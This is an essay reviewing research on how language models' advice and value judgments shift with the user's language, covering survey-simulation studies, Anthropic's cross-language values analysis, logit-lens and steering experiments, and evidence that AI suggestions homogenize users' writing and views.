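Naming China instead of the United States lowered DeepSeek's score by about 20 points when the prompt was in Chinese, but by only about 6 when it was in English. A person who describes this friend in Chinese and mentions China would probably not be told that the friend should see a therapist, while someone who gives the same description in English probably would.

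The depression ratings are less clear. GPT-4o rated the friend 1.5 points more depressed in English than in Chinese, and 2.3 points more depressed when the prompt named China rather than the United States. Country mattered slightly more than language here, though both effects are tiny. DeepSeek's ratings averaged 62.9 in English but were exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, which looks more like a default number than an assessment.

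People who speak both languages shift in the same direction. *Culturally Anchored Mental-Health Attitudes* (Heller, Grant and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,120 participants. Bilingual people whose native language was Chinese endorsed mental health treatment more strongly in English than in Chinese, both in the United States and in mainland China. Heller and colleagues also found that people's recommendations in English did not depend on how attached they were to traditional Asian values.

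This comparison supports adaptation more directly than most of the evidence on self and family, because the models were imitating bilingual people and their answers shifted in the same direction as bilingual people's answers do. However, Jia and colleagues did not give their question to people, so the comparison cannot show whether the size of DeepSeek's 31-point difference is realistic or a large exaggeration. The experiment also used a single two-sentence message, so the results might differ for a friend with other symptoms.

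### How Anthropic measured values in conversations

All the experiments described so far used prompts that researchers chose. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead analyses 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

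The list of values came from *Values in the Wild*, an earlier project in which Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. Anthropic's researchers grouped those with similar meanings into 339 broader values, such as encouragement, accuracy and harm reduction. A Claude model then read each conversation and marked each of the 339 as present or absent in Claude's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

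Comparing languages on 339 separate values would be unwieldy, so the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that contain encouragement, for example, often contain positive framing as well, and less often contain rigour. Dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, turns such patterns into a few axes. Roughly speaking, each value gets a weight on each axis, and a conversation's position depends on the weights of the values present in it. Four axes resulted:

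| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

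Users of different languages may ask for different things. If Hindi speakers asked for emotional support more often, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it responded to the same request the same way in every language. To compare replies to similar requests, the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

The controls bring the result closer to the effect of language alone, but they also remove one way Claude might adapt. If Hindi speakers mention duty to their parents more often and Claude supports the values they mention, some of that support would count as a response to the user rather than to the language. The analysis therefore can't show the full difference between the answers Hindi and English speakers receive.

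### Warm in Hindi, rigorous in Russian

Claude's replies differed most between languages in whether they leaned towards warmth or rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language, humour and praise for people's ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Dutch it leaned towards candour, including admitting errors, and in Indonesian towards getting the task done.

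According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. The technique selects axes that summarise many replies, whether or not they matter to a good life. Claude could give family duty more weight in Hindi and personal freedom more weight in Russian without much effect on any of the four.

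An average difference also does little to predict any one reply. The largest gap Anthropic reports between two of its models is in caution, where Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. A gap of that size between languages would be hard to notice in a single conversation, though it could add up over many.

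Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, also assigned the labels. It might label a polite formula that Hindi requires as warmth, or miss an equally warm but plainer phrase in Russian. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The axes agree with Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, but this is not an independent check.

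### Does a different manner mean a different view of life?

Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which two people ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They might come away with different impressions of the plan's quality because Claude framed its assessment differently. Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation between languages is desirable.

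Suppose the plan requires each of them to give up a secure job. The Hindi speaker hears mostly encouragement and resigns, while the Russian speaker hears mostly doubts and stays. Their lives would differ considerably, although Claude never told either of them that ambition matters more than security. A change in the model's manner between languages can affect how people live even if what it treats as a good life stays the same.

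Warmth is neither an individualist nor an interdependent value. A model that affirms people's ideas would encourage both a son who wants to move home to his parents and a daughter who wants to take a job abroad. To find out whether a model's view of the good life differs between languages, researchers would have to hold the user's wishes constant and see whether the model still favoured the parents more in one language than in another.

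The ten-country audit came closer to doing this, since every user sent the same dilemmas, and the Hindi replies were clearly less individualist than the English ones. But a manner like the one Anthropic describes could have contributed to this difference. If Claude writes more gently in Hindi, it may say more about the parents' feelings, and a judge could score the reply as more collectivist even when the recommendation is the same.

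Manner arguably deserves to be taken more seriously. Huang, Durmus and colleagues define values as normative considerations that a model's replies state or demonstrate, so by that definition encouragement and accuracy are values in their own right. Harmony is also part of a good life on the interdependent view. Someone who holds this view would see avoiding a confrontation with a father-in-law as part of the goal, not merely a polite way to reach it.

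Won and Hu's examples include replies that differ only in manner and detail, and replies that recommend different actions. When a user complained that his wife kept changing their plans, one of the Gemma models chose confrontation both in its German reply and in its reply as a native German speaker. The first suggested finding a calm moment and asking whether she was afraid of committing herself, while the second proposed a deadline for confirming plans. In the case of the boyfriend who "didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 changed the action it recommended.

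Other evidence also suggests that the language of the prompt can change more than a reply's tone. Jain and Chopra translated all the non-English replies into English and asked a judge model which of six cultures each one reflected. The judge usually picked the culture that matched the original language, although the questions contained no cultural cues. This isn't evidence of different values, because a reply that mentions an Indian exam or a Chinese app is easy to place but may give exactly the same advice as the English reply.

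Claude's positions may change less than its manner. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet, both as survey questions and as requests for advice, and found that adding cultural context produced negligible shifts. The experiment varied the stated context but not the language, so Claude might still take a different position in Hindi. A more direct test would combine this experiment with Won and Hu's method by having a model write its advice about the ageing parents in each language and then choose between staying in the city and moving home. The choices would show whether a warmer reply also leads to a different decision.

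## Why answers shift or stay the same across languages

Researchers have measured how much models' answers change between languages far more often than they have tested why. Four explanations each fit some of the results. Models may have too little information about how populations differ. Their training text may cover some languages much better than others. They may work out their answers in something close to English, whatever language the user writes in. Developers also train models to behave consistently, which may give them the same character in every language.

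### What models know about different populations

A model can adapt to Hindi speakers only if it has learned something about what they value. Researchers usually test this by having the model predict how other people would answer. Because that is a different task from giving its own answer, accurate predictions show only that the model could adapt its answers.

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predict how satisfied 64,000 World Values Survey respondents were with life. The respondents came from 64 countries, 1,000 from each. The models were given up to 46 details about each person, such as age, job, health, religion and country. The published prompt is in English. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with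 1.37 for an ordinary regression, which had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents' actual answers.

The models did worst at predicting differences between countries. Among people with similar profiles, actual satisfaction ranged by country from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the predicted country differences mostly stayed within half a point of that level. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models rated them about the same or lower, even though the prompt named the country.

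The models also gave too much weight to education as a source of satisfaction, and too little to how much freedom people feel they have. Income matters more to satisfaction in poorer countries, but the models gave it nearly the same weight everywhere.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarities in wording. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research about invented experiences. In one example, listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion had opposite effects on life satisfaction. They then asked the models about five new descriptions whose meanings lay between these two. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly from one end to the other, while Claude's changed much less. A model that generalizes this way might predict a Peruvian's satisfaction mainly from text about people elsewhere with similar jobs and health.

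When the researchers added a sentence telling Claude that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its predictions for four African countries moved towards the survey results. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence didn't mention that region.

### When less variation is not ignorance

Newer models still predict less variation in life satisfaction than people report. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026), Powdthavee had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories, again with an English prompt. Within income groups, people's answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The standard deviation of the models' predictions ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna (60% lower) to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24% lower).

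This doesn't necessarily mean that the models lack information. People with identical profiles still differ in satisfaction, for reasons the profile leaves out:

**Variance between people** = variance between profiles + variance within profiles

The best single guess for each profile is roughly the average answer of everyone who fits it, so such guesses reproduce only the variance between profiles. If profiles account for 20% of the variance, the best guesses would have √0.20, or about 45%, of the human standard deviation, a reduction of 55%. Powdthavee found the same reduction for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The regressions in the study also produced too little variation, even though they were fitted to real answers.

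The same explanation doesn't account for the flattened country differences in the earlier study. If a model guessed the right average for every profile in Mexico and in the United States, the difference between the two countries would remain. Because it disappeared, the models must have either lacked the information or failed to use it.

Powdthavee also found that all six models reproduced the tendency for life satisfaction to vary more among poor people than among most better-off groups. Removing income from the profiles barely changed this pattern in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions, so other details, such as education and occupation, must have been enough to produce it. Models can evidently use indirect clues about a person, which makes it more puzzling that they often make so little use of the prompt language.

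### Recent models and cultural change

Models from 2026 do much better at predicting national values. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four of them in English to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer ten World Values Survey questions. The topics included God, happiness, abortion and the qualities children should learn. The researchers turned the answers into positions on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. On this map, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

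| Model | Average error, no country named | Average error, country named | Years behind the latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 |

Naming the country in the prompt removed about 60% to 70% of the error. When no country was named, the models' answers were further from the typical country than the centre of the map is, so their default is not a world average. When a country was named, the models mostly placed countries about as far apart as the survey does, although Claude placed them too close together on the axis from traditional to secular values.

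The last column shows how old the best-matching survey was when the prompt gave no year. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't bring the answers closer to it. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. In six other countries, including India and Japan, values had reversed direction. The models reproduced these reversals in only 4 of 24 cases, counting a reversal as reproduced if the model's answers turned sharply at the right time and moved at least half as far as the country's values had. Even a model that adapted perfectly to Japanese users could therefore be reflecting values that Japan held years earlier.

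### A question about freedom and security

All of these studies used English prompts, so they show what models can predict about a country but not whether prompting in its language improves the predictions. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 27 countries where people mainly speak English, Chinese, Arabic or Spanish. Eight open models, which anyone can download and run, predicted answers to World Values Survey questions in English and in the local language, using the survey's own translations. Every prompt named the country.

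When the survey had people choose whether freedom or security is more important, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. Prompted in English to answer as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100%. Prompted in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2%. The gap between the model's probability for freedom and the share of Jordanians who chose it fell from 90 percentage points in English to about 11 in Arabic.

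Jian and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the model's distribution of answers with people's:

**Accuracy** = 1 − JSD(people, model)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions is 0 when they are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when they have no answers in common, and the model's accuracy on the Jordanian question would be 0.24 in English and 0.98 in Arabic.

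The model clearly had some information about Jordan that it did not use when prompted in English, even though the prompt named the country. But Jian and colleagues chose the Jordanian example as an illustration, and most changes were much smaller. Prompting in local languages usually improved accuracy, but the Llama 3 models became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries and the smallest Qwen model for Spanish-speaking ones. In four of the eight models, accuracy improved mainly for certain language groups, so it did not become more even across countries. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by contrast, naming a country in an English prompt generally worked better than prompting in its language.

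Other errors look more like missing information. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, a model from China, predicted about 40% for both countries when asked in English. Adding the same group's answers to three related questions to each prompt nearly halved the variation in GLM-4-9B's accuracy across countries.

Lack of information therefore explains some wrong predictions, especially by smaller and older models, but it doesn't explain why a model that can describe a population's values often leaves them out of its answer when the prompt's language is the only cue to that population.

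### Uneven training text

A model learns what people value largely from what they write. If a language has little text online, the model is trained on fewer of its speakers' arguments about marriage, work or ageing parents and may rely on patterns from English instead. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that 49.7% of websites are in English and 0.04% in Hindi, although about 350 million people speak Hindi as their first language.

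Kazemi and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 94 World Values Survey questions in 21 languages, naming the country each time. The share of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44% in the newer GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. Both models are now old, and the link was already weaker in the newer one. The researchers also left out questions about happiness and well-being, so the result bears only indirectly on the good life.

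Their definition of an error may have exaggerated the link. An answer counted as wrong under this condition:

**Error** if |model's answer − people's average| ≥ 50% of people's average

When people average 8 on a ten-point scale, the model's answer counts as an error only if it is at least 4 points off, but when they average 2, 1 point is enough. On the survey's ethical questions, 1 means "never justifiable", so the test is stricter for populations that strongly condemn an act. Ethical values were one of three topics on which GPT-4o made clearly more errors in languages with little text. Some of the difference may therefore come from where people's answers fall on the scale.

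More training text in a language should also make a model more fluent in it, so greater fluency might bring a better cultural fit. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's. They used Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese prompts that named no country. Each prompt had the model imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. They compared the share of replies in favour with the share of people in favour in the World Values Survey and its European sister project.

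In the Gemma family, models with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. In the OpenAI family, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the match became significantly worse as skills improved. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese.

Three models per family are too few to establish a general rule, and values in the countries studied are fairly similar. Even the best match was weak, with a correlation of about 0.4. The strongest predictor of a good match was how consistently a model answered reworded versions of the same questions, so some of what looks like poor cultural fit may be noise.

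Jian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of text. They compared Llama-2-7B with versions that other developers had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. Average accuracy improved for all six languages. The gain for Arabic was only about 1.6%, and results ranged from a gain of 3.4% for Morocco to a loss of 1.2% for Jordan, perhaps because much of the Arabic text comes from other countries.

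The amount of text in a language can't explain everything about recent models either. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries that the models in Daryani and colleagues' study placed least accurately, though most of their languages have plenty of text online. The error was smallest for Iran. Uneven amounts of text also don't easily explain why DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers are Chinese, gave survey answers closer to those of Germans and Americans than to those of Chinese people. Their developers may have used a lot of English text, or material written by American models, but the survey experiments can't show which.

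### Thinking in something close to English

A model could have enough text in Hindi and still work out its answers in a form shaped mainly by English. Researchers study this with a technique called the logit lens, which makes a model's unfinished work readable:

1. The model turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers.
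2. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large table with one row for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next word a score, called a logit.
3. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The logit lens carries out steps 2 and 3 early, on the vector from a middle layer. The result is the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

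In symbols, with h for the vector after a given layer and W for the table, and leaving out a rescaling step:

**Early guess** = softmax(W × h)

Researchers found that when models processed sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, they first formed something close to English for words that carry much of the meaning, then translated it. If a French sentence is about to end in *fleur*, for example, a model's middle layers might favour "flower" and only the later ones *fleur*.

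A second experiment used activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal numbers to push its output towards, for example, a particular topic. Steering worked better with vectors calculated from English text than with vectors calculated from text in the language of the prompt and reply. This suggests that English-like representations affect the output and are not just a by-product of the lens.

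The Chinese word *xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety", covers respect, care and gratitude towards parents. If a model treats it as close to the English word "obedience", its advice in Chinese may present the parents' wishes mainly as a limit on the child's freedom.

But a representation can be close to English without being close to American values. Indians, Nigerians and Singaporeans also write in English, and English text describes many views of family life. The lens can show only items from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that belongs to no language may appear as an English word because that is the nearest one available. Anthropic found that Claude uses the same features for "small" in English, French and Chinese, which fits a shared set of concepts at least as well as it fits a model that works internally in English. The model must also keep some information about the prompt's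 language, or it couldn't reply in that language.

Piper observed that Claude reasoned in English before answering in another language. That reasoning is text the model writes, whereas the lens examines numbers inside the model. Summarizing an Arabic question in English could weaken the cultural clue, because the model then bases its answer partly on its own English words. But ChatGPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, answered Piper's agree-or-disagree questions just as uniformly, so Claude might have given the same answers after reasoning in Arabic.

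Won and Hu's advice experiment also suggests that reasoning in English does not necessarily remove the effect of the prompt's language. Most of the shift away from confrontation remained when models read a question in another language but wrote their advice in English. To test Piper's idea directly, researchers could ask a model the same Arabic question many times, with the model reasoning in Arabic half the time and in English the other half, and compare the answers.

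If a model is English-centred, that might explain why its answers are similar across languages, but not why some still change. It also explains little about the differences between models, since several that probably learned mainly from English text shifted by different amounts or in opposite directions.

### Training that makes languages more alike

Developers have good reason to make models consistent across languages, since a medical question asked in Greek should get as accurate an answer as one asked in English. A common method is to translate English questions and good answers to them into other languages, then train the model on all the versions. If the English answer to a dilemma about ageing parents is "it's your life", the model learns to give that answer in Greek too.

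Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured what such training does to answers that should differ. The right emergency telephone number, for example, depends on the country, unlike the proportion of water in the human body. The researchers tested a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One set of questions covered general knowledge, and the other covered local customs and facts. They removed country names from the local questions, so the language was the only clue to which answer was right.

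They compared four ways of bringing languages closer together:

- training on translated questions and answers
- training that also makes the middle layers represent a sentence and its translation alike
- training the model to prefer answers in the user's language, using matched pairs in English and the other language
- steering the model towards English while it answers, without further training

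All four methods improved general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points on average, but made answers to local questions less accurate. The third method reduced local accuracy the most, by 3.4 points, and the first reduced it the least. When asked in another language, the three trained versions of the model each chose answers associated with Britain or the United States more often.

Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers. For each local question, they recorded the vector h in a chosen layer, once with the country named and once without, and averaged the differences. They added a multiple of the result when the model answered new questions:

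**Local direction (v)** = average of (h with the country named − h without it)

**Adjusted vector** = h + γ × v

The number γ sets the strength of the push. Applying the push in the middle layers of the model trained on translated answers raised accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered the general knowledge score by only 0.14 points. Steering towards English worked best around layer 20 of 48, and steering towards local answers around layer 28. Applying each in its own layer gave a better balance than using either alone.

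Training for consistency had therefore hidden some local knowledge without deleting it. Steering only partly reversed this effect. The models with the strongest cross-language training responded less to steering, and none of the trained models returned to its original, lower rate of British and American answers.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can make language a weaker clue to culture, but it doesn't show that such training caused the common profile in chatbots' values. The questions had correct answers, unlike a dilemma about parents, and the losses were only a few points. Han and colleagues tested one fairly small model and used only about 6,000 translated training examples per language.

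Training on preferences has less predictable effects. Jian and colleagues trained five models on pairs of answers ranked by either people or GPT, then tested the models' predictions for 59 countries. Most versions became no more accurate, and many became more uneven across countries. Human rankings generally preserved accuracy better than GPT's. If developers use one model to rank another's answers, its preferences could spread to models from different companies. That might help explain why these models' values look so similar, but Jian and colleagues didn't test this.

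Other results show that such training has not made models fully consistent across languages. Jain and Chopra asked Qwen3-14B more than 750 questions in six languages about local culture in 29 regions. Its accuracy on the same questions varied significantly by language (p ≈ 0.00000001). Adding random strings of characters to the questions made the model less accurate, but different strings produced no significant differences (p = 0.80), so the variation between languages came from more than disruption to the prompt.

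Two of the models Jain and Chopra tested offer a partial comparison, though the study didn't try to change this link between language and culture. Sarvam-m and Magistral are both built on the base model Mistral Small. Sarvam-m's developers adapted it for India, and it gave its best advice in English and Hindi, whereas Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Later training can change which languages a model handles well. The study doesn't show whether such training also changes the values in the advice, because the judge scored only its quality.

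Anthropic found that Claude is warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian, which is also evidence against it having a single character in every language. Training may set a model's opinions more firmly than its manner, or the model may keep the typical style of Hindi and Russian text even after training.

### Separating knowledge from its use

The averages for religion in *LLMs and Cultural Values* offer a way to separate what models can say about a population from what they say when only the language changes. Dividing the language shift by the effect of country framing gives a rough measure:

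**Share brought out by language** = (answer in the language − answer in English) / (answer as a person from the country − answer as an American)

The two answers in the lower half of the fraction come from English prompts. Lower ratings mean that religion is more important.

| Language and country | Shift with language alone | Shift with country named in English | Share brought out by language |
|---|---|---|---|
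| Arabic, Egypt | −0.90 | −1.20 | 75% |
| Chinese, China | +0.64 | +1.01 | 63% |
| Hindi, India | −0.09 | −1.01 | 9% |

In English, the models could give answers for Indians and Americans that differed by about a point, but prompting in Hindi produced only 9% of that difference. Lack of information can't explain this. English-centred processing or training for consistency could explain it, but both should also have limited the shift in Arabic, which was much larger. Hindi's tiny share of online text may make it a weaker clue than Arabic. Another possibility is that Arabic training text mentions religion especially often.

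Different explanations seem to fit different results. Missing or unused information best fits the predictions of life satisfaction that understated differences between countries, since those models were given the country's name. Uneven amounts of training text across languages fit the high error rates in languages with little text online, at least for older models. English-centred processing and training for consistency both fit answers that change when the prompt names a country but not when only its language changes. Neither fits advice that becomes less confrontational in Japanese or less individualist in Hindi. Those shifts suggest that the prompt's language still activates associations from the training text, whether accurate or stereotyped.

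An experiment to separate the explanations would start with copies of one open model. Researchers would train some copies on text that Hindi speakers wrote, and others on the same amount of English text translated into Hindi. They would then turn each copy into an assistant in one of two ways, using either translated English answers or answers written by Hindi speakers. Every finished model would do two things:

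- predict how people in India would resolve the dilemma about ageing parents
- give its own advice in Hindi, with no country named, after reasoning in Hindi or in English

If missing information is the main problem, the copies trained on original Hindi text should make better predictions and give advice closer to local opinion. If English reasoning is the problem, the advice should change with the language of the reasoning while the predictions stay the same. If consistency training is responsible, copies that predict equally well should give different advice, depending on which answers they learned from. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of Hindi text would show how much the amount matters.

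The researchers would also have to put the same dilemma to Hindi speakers to see whether a change brings the advice closer to local opinion.

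## Whether a model's answer should follow the user's language

Researchers can use surveys to measure how far a model's answers are from local opinion, but not to settle whether they should be closer. Some people want models to adapt to the culture a language suggests, and others want them to apply the same standards to everyone. Both positions have trouble with users who disagree with most speakers of their language.

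### Fluent Indonesian, American advice

A man in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. It replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to prioritise his own preferences, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. His friend, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin, tells this story in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026) and calls the advice American, because Indonesian families tend to care more about consensus and harmony.

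Barkin then tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Indonesian concepts such as *malu*. Anthropologists describe *malu*, often translated as "shame", as something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The definitions Barkin asked for included this social side, but when a scenario only used the word, all three models treated *malu* as a private emotion. One typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

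Barkin gives examples rather than counts, so it isn't clear how often this happens. The examples also support different conclusions. Misreading *malu* is a mistake about what the user said, and a model should avoid it even if its values are the same in every language. Advice to cut off relatives is a judgement, and an Indonesian with violent relatives may need to hear it.

One objection is that audiences have always adapted foreign media to their own values. Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano, for example, interpret Bollywood films as supporting local ideas of propriety. Barkin replies that those viewers know the films are foreign, whereas a chatbot's advice comes in the user's own language from something that seems attentive and caring. There is some evidence that people don't notice this kind of influence. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written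 with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

### Do users become more alike?

People's values could converge if millions consult the same few models, a risk that *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) calls value homogenization. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had models choose among answers from several cultural regions to 2,182 dilemmas. Models chose the Nordic answer most often in all seven subject areas, including family, where its share was still only 23.9%.

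Experiments on writing show convergence more directly. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts in English, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American texts, on a scale where 1 means practically identical, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards Indians' natural style (d = 0.12). Indian participants who described Diwali without AI often mentioned worship, while those who used it wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

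In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own languages. Each wrote one email alone, one from a direct AI draft and one from an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Direct drafts lowered the Japanese average by 3.70 markers, and indirect drafts raised the American average by 4.90. Drafts that suited the writer's culture changed the averages by only 0.23 and 0.53.

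Much of this pattern follows from how little people edited:

**Change in style** ≈ share of the email taken from the draft × (draft's style − writer's own style)

The share averaged between 87% and 95% for every combination of draft and nationality, so the drafts furthest from a writer's style were bound to cause the largest changes. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts for their strong contrast. In their preparatory tests, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini all wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so an ordinary email tool may already adapt its style somewhat.

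AI can also change what people believe, which a borrowed style doesn't necessarily do. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about subjects that, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, included the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured.

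In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong discuss immoral acts with a chatbot. When it argued for leniency, ratings of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later they averaged 6.81. Neutral chats on other subjects did not change the ratings. In both experiments the researchers had set up the AI to push a position, so the results show that a model can change people's views, but not whether ordinary advice does.

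### One standard in every language

Piper found that models defended a daughter's education as firmly in Hindi and Arabic as in English, and thinks they were right to. On this view, if a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, the number of people who disagree doesn't matter. Piper also likes the idea of people everywhere sharing one reality, while conceding that no AI is neutral and that models should help users make the strongest case for their own views. But a shared reality mainly requires agreement about facts. In every language, a model can give the same facts about the cost of elderly care without ranking a career above parents.

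Survey data show why matching local opinion can be a bad goal. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. To match most survey answers from Tajikistan, a model would have to say that such violence can sometimes be justified.

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether models closer to WEIRD values give fewer answers that violate human rights. Five older models answered World Values Survey questions. For each model, the researchers ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then correlated that ranking with a measure of each of the five WEIRD traits. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter, and an answer counted as a violation if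 at least two of them agreed. In the table, the second column shows the average of the five correlations, and the others show the percentage of answers that counted as violations.

| Model | Closeness to WEIRD countries | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
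| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights holds only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen's rate under the Universal Declaration is almost the same as GPT-3.5's, and Llama-3's is higher than Qwen's. Under the Southeast Asian declaration, GPT-3.5 has the highest rate. GPT-4's lower rate may simply be due to better training.

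The judging is also too inaccurate to measure such small differences reliably. It matched human decisions on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of those answers were violations, a judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 86% of them. Some flagged answers are plainly discriminatory, such as one agreeing that a man who can't father children isn't a real man. But the judges also flagged GPT-4 for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, which describes an abuse without endorsing it.

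The experiment didn't vary the language or ask the models to adapt to anyone, so it can't show that adapting to Hindi speakers would make a model less respectful of rights. The Tajik figure does show that copying majority opinion sometimes would.

### The person behind the language

A model that adapts its answer to the user's language treats the user as a typical speaker of it. Someone who writes in Turkish may have grown up in Berlin, and someone who writes in Arabic may be a Christian or an atheist. People within a country differ so much that even a perfect estimate of the national average would be a poor guide to one user's views. Dissenters may have the most to lose. A woman who doesn't want the marriage her family has arranged, for example, can already hear the majority's view at home and may gain little from a model that repeats it.

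Ignoring the user's language can also favor some users over others, since the model's default answer may suit people in another country better. Language is a better clue to a user's views on some subjects than on others. Almost all Egyptians call religion very important, so a model advising someone in Egyptian Arabic can reasonably assume that faith matters to them, as long as it drops the assumption when the user says otherwise.

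The model could instead ask the user a question. In the dilemma about ageing parents, it might be enough to ask whether the user sees moving home as a duty or as pressure. But every question delays the answer, and a user who wanted quick advice may give up. Setting out several views avoids the delay, but it makes the reply longer and may leave the user without the recommendation they asked for.

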